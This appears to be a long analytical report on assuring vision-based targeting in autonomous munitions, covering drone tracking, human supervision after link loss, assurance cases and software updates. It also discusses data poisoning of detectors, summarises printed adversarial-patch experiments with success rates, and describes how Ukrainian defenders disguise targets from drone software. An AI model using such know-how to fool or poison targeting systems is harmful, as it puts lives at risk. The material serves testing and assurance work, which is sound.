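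Data poisoning is tampering with training images or labels so that the model learns a rule that suits the attacker. A poisoned detector might ignore any vehicle with a particular marking and work normally on all the others, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the fault. Developers run this risk when they gather images from the internet, pay contractors for labels or retrain on recent footage of the enemy. An enemy might poison that footage by parking dummy vehicles where drones will film them, so that analysts label them as real.

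It is uncertain how much these attacks matter in combat. According to *SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, nobody has demonstrated adversarial patches, data poisoning or model theft in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown.

### What captured drones revealed in Ukraine

A captured device can show an enemy what the software looks for. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images and target classes on recovered drone computers because none of them was encrypted.

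The terrain images could help defenders work out where the drones can navigate, and the classes show which objects to disguise. The recovered detector would be even more useful, because defenders could test each disguise on it first. Tom's Hardware does not say whether investigators managed to run it. It reports that they have linked the Jetson Orin to four Russian weapon families, including an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile. A method for extracting data from one of these weapons may therefore help with the others, although their software may differ.

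In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They have also put up roughly 240 miles (390 kilometres) of anti-drone netting. It is not known whether the sheeting works. Tom's Hardware gives no hit rates for covered and uncovered tanks, and a fall in successful attacks could be due to the netting, which stops drones regardless of what their software recognises. A drone that fails to recognise a tank might hit a petrol pump instead. Even if the sheeting works today, Russian developers could photograph covered tanks and retrain the detector on the images.

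Settling the question from combat results alone would take a long time. If sheeting cut the hit rate from 50 to 25 per cent, analysts would need nearly 60 attacks each on covered and uncovered tanks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A quicker test would be to film the same tanks with and without sheeting, from the heights and angles of a real approach, and run the recovered software on both sets of video.

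### How much of the effect survives printing?

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports outdoor tests of how far printed patterns lowered the score that the detector YOLOv3 gave for the presence of an object. Researchers placed the patterns on the roofs of cars, or on the ground beside them, and filmed them from above. The table shows the reductions in per cent. Where it gives several results for printed patterns, they come from different cars, light or motion.

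| Position and place | Random pattern, digital | Designed pattern, digital | Designed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29 | 71 | 66 to 80 |
| Beside the car, side street | 22 | 81 | 25 and 57 |
| Roof, car park | 51 | 88 | 25, 49 and 79 |

In the side street, the roof patterns worked about as well in print as they had on the computer, but those beside the car lost much of their effect. The comparison is rough because the digital figures average the reduction in each car's score, while the printed ones compare average scores from separate videos. The printed tests also had no random pattern as a control. In the car park, one car's score fell by only 25 per cent, less than a random pattern had achieved digitally. A car is hidden only if its score falls below the detector's threshold.

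Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report digital tests in which YOLOv3's mean average precision fell from 56 per cent on clean images to 20 per cent with a random pattern on each car's roof and 6 per cent with a designed one. Most of the loss therefore came from covering part of the car. They suggest that patterns beside a car do worse outdoors because small placement errors or a change of viewpoint alter their position relative to the car. They credit their table of physical results to the 2021 paper, and the figures are the same, so the two papers report only one outdoor trial between them.

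Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, reached the opposite conclusion from tests in a California desert. They fixed printed patterns to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed 22 drone videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). On a computer, their larger pattern had cut one detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to zero. In the desert videos, they found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

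Size probably explains much of this failure. One pattern was the equivalent of 48 metres wide on the ground in the satellite images used to design it, but the printed copy was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital check, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 per cent of its intended size removed its effect. The printed patterns did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs. The experiment shows that these patterns were fragile, but an enemy who designed one for the correct size could do better. The team did not test the small, compressed models that run on edge devices.

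*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments, which measured the effects of height, angle and light separately in simulation. Against a model that outlines vehicles, with the camera pointing almost straight down, the pattern succeeded 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29 per cent when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light mattered less, with success rates between 11 and 17 per cent from morning to evening. These results come from only three vehicles.

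The four object detectors were much harder to fool. The pattern succeeded against them at most 7 per cent of the time, and it never beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. Impressive digital demonstrations may also use a pattern fitted to one image. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a pattern to each image, the attack on the outlining model succeeded on all 24 images, but a single printable pattern designed for every vehicle succeeded on only 42 per cent of them.

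The team then printed the pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to real flying heights. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 13.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is consistent with the 12.1 per cent success rate found in simulation. The bound is too low, however, because the 21 pairs of photographs came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one independent trial, the bound rises to about 35 per cent. The one physical success came from closer range, where the pattern had also been most effective in simulation.

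These experiments are more relevant to surveillance from above than to a weapon's final approach. A munition diving steeply at 30 metres a second is within 30 metres of its target for only the last second, so a roof pattern has little time to have an effect. On a shallow path, the munition's camera mostly captures the vehicle's side.

### Which defences fit on a small computer?

Robust training prepares a model for attacks before deployment. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) blacked out the background in training images and placed random patches on the vehicles, so that the detector learned to use more of each vehicle's features. Trained on fewer than 1,000 images, the detector kept an average confidence above 0.90 on clean images. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best existing defences. The tests included attacks designed with full knowledge of the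 defence, and the paper reports that the gains held against printed patches.

This method changes only the training, so the detector needs no extra computing time in flight. However, the main experiments used a fixed camera above a street, one patch on the roof and no partly hidden cars, so they do not show how well the detector would work against netting or decoys. Robust training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier defence that reduced a detector's mean average precision on clean images by 36 per cent.

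Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee but need far too much computing power. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of each image and combines the answers. Wang and colleagues say this takes thousands of runs per frame. At 21 milliseconds a run, 1,000 runs would take 21 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 420 metres. The guarantee also applies only to limited changes in pixel values, but a patch can completely change the pixels it covers.

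If a weapon attacks only when a camera and a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, both detect a target, a visual decoy also needs a convincing heat signature. But hiding becomes easier, because an opponent needs to fool only one of the sensors. Even without an enemy, two independent detectors that each find 90 per cent of targets will both detect only 81 per cent of them. The second sensor also adds weight, and a second model the size of YOLOv8 Nano would need about 7 watts at 30 frames a second. The two models would take 42 milliseconds per frame if run one after the other, which is too slow for that rate.

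Encryption protects the stored maps, target classes and model of a captured drone. It need not slow the detector much, because the computer can decrypt the model once at start-up. Protecting the key is harder, because a weapon that works without a link has to carry everything it needs to decrypt its own files, and a skilled laboratory may be able to extract the key from the hardware. Encryption also does not stop an enemy from showing pictures to a working device and watching its response, or from designing patterns against a similar public model. It can lock out accident investigators, who learned much of what is known about the Zaporizhzhia drone because its files were readable.

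Using different models across a fleet limits the damage when an adversary discovers a pattern that fools one of them. If a pattern works 80 per cent of the time against one of four equally common models and 5 per cent of the time against each of the other three, it will succeed about 24 per cent of the time across the fleet. Shrestha and colleagues found similar differences between models. One set of patterns had an average success rate of 2 per cent against one outlining model, 21 per cent against another and 78 per cent against a third. Each drone still runs only one model, so using several adds no computation in flight, but it multiplies the testing needed for assurance. If one model needs 3,000 test attacks to support a claim, four models need 12,000.

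### What a red team can and cannot establish

A red team is a group allowed to attack a system as an enemy would. It can find failures that random testing would almost never encounter, and measure how much time, equipment and inside knowledge each attack takes. It can also combine attacks, for example by jamming navigation so that a drone approaches from an angle at which its detector is weak. It matters that the red team is independent of the supplier, because a supplier's own team has a reason to stop looking early and may share the developers' assumptions.

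DARPA has funded work on both defences and attacks. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019 and now complete, aimed to develop theory, defences against broad classes of attack and shared tools for testing them. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build an exemplary red team for the Department of Defense. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER as a 24-month programme of repeated exercises against autonomous ground and air systems. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

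The exercises cover more than printed patterns. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with a model's software environment counts as a valid attack, and that language models are outside the programme's scope. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. According to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), the contract is worth $3.9 million and covers physical, cyber and electronic warfare techniques as well as attacks on the AI itself. These announcements describe plans and contain no test results.

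A red team's results cannot give a stable probability of failure, because its attacks are not a random sample of what enemies will do. Suppose a detector has one serious weakness, and a competent team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any week. A four-week exercise has a 66 per cent chance of missing it, while an enemy who searches for 50 weeks has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding it. The 10 per cent figure is itself a guess, and the actual chance could rise suddenly if the enemy captures a working drone or somebody publishes a better method.

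Testers can still measure the effect of a particular attack. If a red team finds a net that hides a vehicle in 18 of 30 independent flights, the detector's failure rate against that net is about 60 per cent in those conditions. That figure can help a commander decide whether to use the weapon where such nets are common, but it does not predict how well the enemy's next design will work.

If a red team fails to break a system, the assurer can therefore make only a claim limited to the team's resources and the test conditions. For example, the assurer might claim that six specialists with a working drone, its model files and four weeks could not use materials that a field unit could carry to reduce recall below 70 per cent at ranges of 50 to 150 metres. If a munition may land unexploded behind enemy lines, the red team should have a complete device from the start, because the enemy may soon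 have one.

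## Can a person supervise a system that has lost its link?

A person watching a drone's video can catch some errors that tests and onboard monitors miss, but only while the video arrives and the drone still accepts commands. How much protection this gives depends on which decision the person makes and when the link fails.

### Designation, approval and abort

An operator designates an object by selecting it, for example by marking one truck on a screen. Approval authorises force against that object, and an abort withdraws the approval after the attack has begun. One tap may both designate and approve, but these are separate judgements. An operator may correctly recognise a launcher and still refuse to attack it because people are standing beside it.

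When the link fails, the drone keeps the approval and the target designation, which consists of the truck's stored image and last position. Nobody can update the approval, and the operator can no longer abort the attack. An automatic fallback can stop the attack for reasons engineers programmed in advance, but not for something only the operator would have noticed.

If an operator locks a drone on to a parked truck 500 metres away and the link fails immediately, nobody can intervene during the 20 seconds the drone takes to arrive at 25 metres a second. In that time a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 28 metres, and a bus at 10 metres a second covers 200. If the truck drives directly away at 10 metres a second, the drone needs 33 seconds to catch it.

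Even a link that fails late in the attack may leave a person too little time to decide. ARI, a US advocacy organisation, wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. It argues that people need about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding improves for up to about 7 seconds. These figures come partly from a laboratory study of car drivers, so they are a rough guide. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers 125 metres in 5 seconds. If it then banks at 45 degrees, it needs about another 54 metres to miss the truck by 30 metres. The link would therefore have to work until the drone was about 180 metres from the truck.

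Engineers also have to decide what happens if the link fails after designation but before approval. If the drone holds fire, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. If it attacks anyway, the approval step offers no protection. Testers can check what the drone does by cutting the link at random points in an approach.

### How a tracker ends up on the wrong object

A typical tracker stores an image of the designated object, searches around its expected position in each new frame and picks the best match. Many trackers also update the stored image as the object's appearance changes. If the designated object is a truck that passes behind trees while a similar truck drives by, the second truck may become the best match. Once the tracker updates its stored image from the second truck, its confidence can rise again, with no sign that the target has changed.

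Researchers have recorded several such errors in aerial video. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) shows a conventional tracker confusing two cars after a bridge hid them. In an example from *Continuous Marine Tracking via Autonomous UAV Handoff* (2025), a similar-looking part of the background misled every tracker but one. A tracker can also fail because its starting box is wrong, as in one video in *Detector-Augmented SAMURAI for Long-Duration Drone Tracking* (2026), where the tracker followed an unrelated object and never recovered.

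Published rates of tracking errors are harder to find than examples. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 trackers on video from a small drone that deliberately made sharp manoeuvres. Each tracker made between 256 and 6,452 identity switches, in which it changed the number it had given an object. The published scores imply about 263,000 labelled object positions in the test videos, so the tracker with the fewest switches made about one per 1,000 positions and the one with the most made about one per 40. These rates are not the chance that a weapon will change targets, because the trackers follow dozens of objects at once and some switches occur when a tracker loses a car and then gives the same car a new number.

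*Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two single-object trackers in conditions closer to those of terminal guidance. The team, led from the French-German Research Institute of Saint-Louis, added artificial obstructions to drone video and simulated ten updates a second with a processing delay, to match the trackers' speed on a Jetson AGX Orin. In videos containing similar objects, the trackers followed the target for an average of 61 and 51 per cent of the video before first losing it completely. In videos with rapid motion, the averages were 16 and 15 per cent.

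The team then added a filter that predicts the target's movement and corrects for the camera's. This raised the averages to 65 and 61 per cent with similar objects, and to 24 and 25 per cent with rapid motion. The filter ignores the tracker's output when the tracker's confidence is low, but Borne and colleagues acknowledge that the filter still accepts a wrong match with high confidence. Their figures include every complete loss of the target, whether or not the tracker moved to another object.

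*Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (2026) measures the drift rate error, the share of frames in which a tracker reports a position entirely off a visible target. On non-aerial video with many similar objects, it was 10 per cent for a standard tracker and 8 per cent for an improved one. By contrast, *Banshee* (2026), a study of attacks on drone trackers, found negligible target switching without an attack, even with added noise. The results may both be right, because adding noise is a different test from hiding a target among similar vehicles.

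An assurer needs to know what share of locks end on the wrong object, which none of these studies measured. A tracker that updates ten times a second makes 200 estimates in a 20-second lock. If errors are independent, it must go wrong in no more than about 1 estimate in 3,900 to have a 95 per cent chance of staying on the right truck throughout. Testers could park a similar truck nearby, briefly hide the designated one and record where each lock ends. If none of about 300 independent locks ended on the wrong truck, that would support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent do so under those conditions.

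Even perfect tracking would not account for changes in the scene after approval. If a bus stops beside the truck, the tracker can stay on the truck and guide the drone to a strike that the operator would have called off. A second detector could look for people near the target, but it would also miss some of them.

### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even with a working link, the operator has to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was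 right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, and guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice.

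*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time when the AI advice was wrong on the easier pictures, compared with about 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser was described as well tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but an exaggerated claim about testing could mislead them.

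The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because it appears to include trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 519 that 236 cadets would produce with five easier pictures each and AI advice on 44 per cent of them.

The important figure for supervision is how many of the machine's mistakes get past the person. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time during practice. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, they would have agreed with about 23 of every 100 wrong AI answers from the start and switched to another 8, letting about 31 through. Civilians, who were right 52 per cent of the time during practice, would have let about 66 through. These estimates are rough, but they show that resisting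 bad advice helps only if the person can do the task.

Operators may do worse than the cadets, because the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the software's box first. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a vehicle that the software has failed to mark. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. A better detector could therefore weaken supervision. If a detector's errors fall from 10 to 5 but the operator still misses 3, the same number of errors goes uncaught.

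Both kinds of mistake have happened in combat. In 2003, US Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. According to ARI, the operator in the first case had less than ten seconds. The Army then ordered crews to keep launchers on standby, so that firing required an extra human step. In the second case, a director ordered launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that this would automatically start an engagement. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

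One person supervising many drones has even less time for each. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes that rescue drones ask a person for help when their vision seems unreliable. If too many asked at once, the operator would deal with the most urgent, and the others would act autonomously until the operator was free. That may be acceptable in a search for survivors, but in an attack by ten drones, all 20 seconds from their targets, an operator who needs 5 seconds for each can check only four.

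Testers also lack established ways to measure this kind of supervision. The US Department of Defense says its models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

### Limits set before launch

If nobody will be able to supervise the drone, commanders can restrict what it may do before they launch it.

| Limit | What it should prevent | What the drone needs to enforce it |
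|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside a boundary | Its own position and the target's |
| Time | Attacks based on old information | A clock |
| Target class | Attacks on other kinds of object | A reliable detector |
| Number of engagements | Repeated mistakes | A counter |
| Abort conditions | Attacks in listed circumstances, such as loss of position or people near the target | A sensor or detector for each condition |

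Time limits and counters are the easiest to assure. An area limit depends on navigation, which jamming can disrupt. A limit on target class depends on the detector, whose mistakes the limits are supposed to contain. But a counter on each drone does not limit the whole group, because ten single-use munitions can each make the same mistake.

Limits on area and time give the detector fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose an area contains 20 civilian lorries, and the detector has an independent 2 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a launcher. If the drone examines them all, the chance of at least one mistake is 33 per cent. In a smaller area with five lorries, it is 10 per cent. If another ten lorries enter the larger area during an hour's search, the chance rises to 45 per cent. A commander needs to know roughly what is in the area to set useful limits.

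The limits must also cover the route, or the drone may hit a building on the way, as one apparently did in Zaporizhzhia.

### Do such limits amount to human control?

The argument that a person can supervise such a system starts from weapons that armies already use. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but the person who orders the shot has decided where it should land and why. The US government has argued that human judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons quoted by ARI, points out that homing missiles and torpedoes are already "fire and forget". He thinks that in many cases people need only keep authority over the targets. His view supports terminal guidance towards an object that a person has designated, but he considers weapons that choose their own targets to have a "qualitatively different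 degree of risk".

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position. In 2021 it recommended limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous attacks, partly to preserve human judgement about each attack. It also called for human supervision and the ability to intervene in time, neither of which is possible when the weapon has no link.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who have studied automated air defences, are more sceptical. According to ARI's summary of their 2021 report, decades of automation have gradually turned operators into people who approve a machine's decisions, so human control can exist in doctrine but mean little in practice. Their findings show that a formal human role is weak evidence of control, but they concern crews who could still intervene, so they do not directly show that limits set before launch fail. ARI wants people to have time to decide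 before each engagement, and says they also need training and a clear view of why the software recommends a target.

The disagreement is about whether a decision about a class of objects can replace a decision about a particular one. The two are nearly the same for a warship alone in open water, but very different for lorries in a town, where the software may apply the description the commander approved to a vehicle nobody has seen. Limits preserve human judgement to the extent that the commander can foresee what the weapon might hit, which requires recent information about the area and a detector error rate measured in similar conditions. Without these, a commander who authorises an attack has little control over whom it kills.

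## How is the evidence combined and kept valid after updates?

Whoever approves a weapon has to reach a single decision from several kinds of evidence: an error rate on a set of images, timings from the device, a monitor's record of catching errors, and trials with operators. An assurance case combines this evidence into one argument. It also helps an assurer see which evidence no longer applies when developers change the software or troops move to a new region.

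### Claims, arguments and evidence

The best-known kind of assurance case is the safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as evidence with a clear argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Regulations and standards in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

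A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector mistakes fewer than 1 in 500 civilian vehicles for launchers". The evidence might be a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why the report supports the claim: the test vehicles resembled those in the area of operation, the testers used the final build, and the developers had never seen the images. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation. They split the top claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly, and record the assumptions beside the claims that need them.

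### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers build the safety case in six stages while they build the model, filling in a template argument at each stage. The team's example is a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

In the scoping stage, engineers set the detector's requirements by deciding how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, then allowing for braking distance and for the many frames in which each sign appears. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

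Per-frame requirements can be misleading. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one of twenty signs in every frame but always finds the other nineteen could meet the 95 per cent requirement.

Developers next turn these requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to maintain a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because this score combines several kinds of error, developers must also show that any model reaching 0.90 meets all three original requirements.

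The data stage requires images that are relevant to the place and camera, have accurate labels, include enough examples of each class, and cover the listed conditions. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not appear on British roads. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. The listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, and the example requires images of each combination that could occur.

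During the learning stage, developers log their design choices and select a model from several candidates. Testers verify the model on images that the developers have never seen. Because many of these images are deliberately difficult, testers cannot use the pass rate to estimate the failure rate in service unless they reweight it with an operational profile. They can also increase simulated fog until the score falls below 0.90, then argue that the detector is robust if fog in service will be lighter.

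For deployment, developers record their assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs, and rerun the verification on the edge device. They continue to look for problems once the system is in service. When hospitals began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers discovered a hazard they had missed during design. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue. Similarly, a drone's detector could label an object correctly but draw the box around it badly, which would distort the distance estimate.

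AMLAS covers one machine-learning component, so developers also need a safety case for the whole system. Paterson and colleagues say it remains unclear how to define precise safety metrics, justify the data and keep the evidence valid in service. Other teams have used AMLAS for automatic braking for pedestrians and for wildfire alerts. Those projects show that AMLAS can be used in practice, but not that systems developed with it fail less often.

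### A worked case for an onboard vehicle detector

A hypothetical munition with no data link searches an assigned area and attacks missile launchers. The top claim is that it attacks something other than a launcher in fewer than 1 in 100 missions flown in one named region, in clear daylight and at heights of 50 to 150 metres. The evidence in the table is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What it supports, at 95% confidence |
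|---|---|---|
| Operator: the assigned area contains at most five other vehicles | 40 rehearsals, 2 with more than five | At most 15% of areas contain more |
| Data: the test vehicles resemble those in the region | Video of 1,500 vehicles filmed there in the past two months | No figure; a reviewer has to judge |
| Model: the detector rarely mistakes another vehicle for a launcher | No mistakes on the 1,500 vehicles | At most 0.2% of vehicles mistaken |
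| Deployed build: the device performs as well as the workstation | The same result on the final hardware, with every frame processed in time | The 0.2% limit also applies to the device |
| Monitor: it catches most of the detector's mistakes | 20 of 29 mistakes caught in simulated fog | At least 52% caught |
| Fallback: the munition breaks off safely after an alarm | 59 flights with a simulated alarm, no failures | At least 95% succeed |

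If the area contains five other vehicles and the detector has a 0.2 per cent chance of mistaking each one, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1 per cent. Up to 15 per cent of areas may contain more vehicles. If each of those areas contains 20, the chance there is 3.9 per cent, and the average over all areas is 0.85 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 3.9 = 1.4 per cent. The monitor and fallback together stop about half of these mistakes (0.52 × 0.95 = 0.49). That leaves a wrong-attack rate of about 0.7 per cent, so the top claim appears to hold.

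The monitor is the weakest part of the argument. Without it, the rate would be 1.4 per cent and the claim would fail, but the evidence that it works comes from foggy conditions, which the stated domain excludes. In clear daylight, mistakes are more likely to involve lorries that look like launchers, and a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar images may not flag those.

Developers could test the monitor on such lorries, but it may be easier to film another 1,500 vehicles. If the detector made no mistakes on any of the 3,000, the limit would fall to 0.1 per cent per vehicle and the wrong-attack rate to about 0.7 per cent, without relying on the monitor. The developers could then keep the monitor on the munition but remove it from the argument.

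The operator claim also needs scrutiny. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can assess a weapon's reliability without considering who uses it and in what context. If experienced staff drew the 40 areas from fresh images, the result may not apply to tired crews working from week-old images.

### Who certifies a weapon that operates itself?

Somebody in the armed forces has to accept the finished case. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues) examines how the Royal Navy does this. Peter Spayne is a Royal Navy weapon engineer researching the assurance of lethal autonomous weapons at Cranfield University. In the navy's current system, equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate", and training authorities prepare people to "operate safely". *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025)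 gives the example of a handgun, whose design and maintenance are certified, while the soldier is qualified to decide when to fire.

When a weapon's software decides whether to fire, the two kinds of approval overlap. Training authorities know how to train people but not how to check training data, and the usual software certification does not suit a model whose decisions are hard to predict. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose that assurers certify such a weapon as "safe to operate itself safely". Assurers would examine the weapon's software, platform, connected systems, training data, surroundings and effects on communities. A new weapon would receive only interim accreditation. The authorities could grant full accreditation after extensive safe use and withdraw it at any time.

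The team also interviewed 20 people from the Ministry of Defence and industry, and most of them confused automation with autonomy. The proposed process includes deciding whether the system needs autonomy at all, given the cost. The team expects that some systems will never qualify, and does not think it is viable for now to buy systems for widespread use that are autonomous as a rule.

The proposal shows who would have to check what, but it is hypothetical. It does not specify how much safe use should be required for full accreditation. Even counting safe uses would be difficult for a single-use munition that leaves no record.

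### Can a case justify a decision already made?

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people often write them to support a decision they have already made. An author who expects approval looks for evidence in favour and stops when the document seems complete. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. After that review, the Ministry of Defence created the system that Spayne and colleagues studied.

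One reply is to include counter-arguments in the case. For each claim, the people writing the case record what could make it false and how they checked. Beside the monitor claim, they would write "the monitor may catch only mistakes caused by fog", and leave the objection open until somebody had tested the monitor on similar-looking lorries. This works only if they think of the right objections.

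Independent reviewers may think of others, particularly if they see the raw results and do not depend on the supplier for future work. They should start before the buyer commits to a delivery date, while a negative finding can still change the decision.

Another remedy is to quantify the doubt. The worked case relies on four limits, each with 95 per cent confidence. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent, so the combined result has only 80 per cent confidence. To reach 95 per cent overall, each limit would need 98.75 per cent confidence, which would take about 2,190 vehicles without a mistake instead of 1,500.

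Test statistics do not capture every doubt. Suppose a reviewer sees a 10 per cent chance that the filmed vehicles do not represent those in the area, and expects a wrong-attack rate of 5 per cent in that case. The overall estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 per cent, which is above the limit, and further tests on the same vehicles would not reduce it. The reviewer's 10 per cent is a judgement, and a biased author could choose 1 per cent instead, but writing the figure down at least lets others challenge it.

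### When a more accurate version is more dangerous

A regression is something that an earlier version of the software got right and a newer one gets wrong. Suppose the old version classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new version 9,200. The new version fixes 500 of the old errors and introduces 300 regressions. If the two versions were equally accurate, the chance of a split as uneven as 500 to 300 would be less than one in a billion, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

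An update that fixes 500 errors and introduces 300 can still make the weapon more dangerous. Suppose all 500 fixes are launchers that the old version missed, while the new errors are 280 missed launchers and 20 ambulances labelled as launchers. If a commander considers a wrong strike 100 times as bad as a missed launcher, and a missed launcher counts as one point of harm, the fixes remove 500 points and the new errors add 280 + 2,000 = 2,280. Crews may also have learned where the old version fails, but they will have no experience of the new errors.

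In the worked case, a single regression would defeat the top claim. If a new version mistook one of the 1,500 vehicles for a launcher, the upper limit would rise from 0.2 to 0.32 per cent per vehicle, and the wrong-attack rate from 0.7 to 1.1 per cent.

Developers should therefore set a separate limit for each dangerous kind of new error. They also need to compare each version with both the previous version and a fixed reference. If a rule allows each update to lose up to half a percentage point of accuracy on ambulances, ten updates could lose five points without breaking it. If developers keep adjusting the model to the same test images, those images stop being independent evidence, so testers need to add new ones.

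### Which changes require which tests?

Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. For example, if an update uses a newer software library than developers assumed, they need evidence that it is compatible. Developers can also use the log of assumptions to identify what to retest, because a claim needs new evidence when one of its assumptions stops being true. For the worked case, the list might look like this.

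| Change | Parts of the case in doubt | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Model, deployed build, monitor | All recorded vehicles on the device; monitor; some complete flights |
| New compiler, driver or number format | Deployed build, monitor | Comparison of decisions on the device; timing; monitor threshold |
| New camera or lens | Data, model, deployed build, monitor | New images from that camera; distance estimates; complete flights |
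| New confidence threshold | Model, monitor | Recalculation from stored scores; monitor |
| Heavier warhead or new airframe | Fallback | Flights that break off an attack at full weight |
| New planning software or crew training | Operator | Rehearsals |
| New region, season or enemy disguise | Data, model, monitor, operator | Labelled images from the area; rehearsals; red-team trials |

A new region, season or disguise can invalidate evidence although nobody has changed the software, so the case also needs an expiry date.

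Testers can repeat most image tests on recorded video, but they still need some test flights, because a new software version may steer the aircraft differently and so change the images its camera captures.

### Fleets with mixed versions

An army rarely updates every munition at once. Some are in sealed crates, some are with units without a network connection, and some may have an older camera that the new model does not support. With three model versions, two cameras and two compilers, a fleet could contain 12 different builds, each needing its own evidence.

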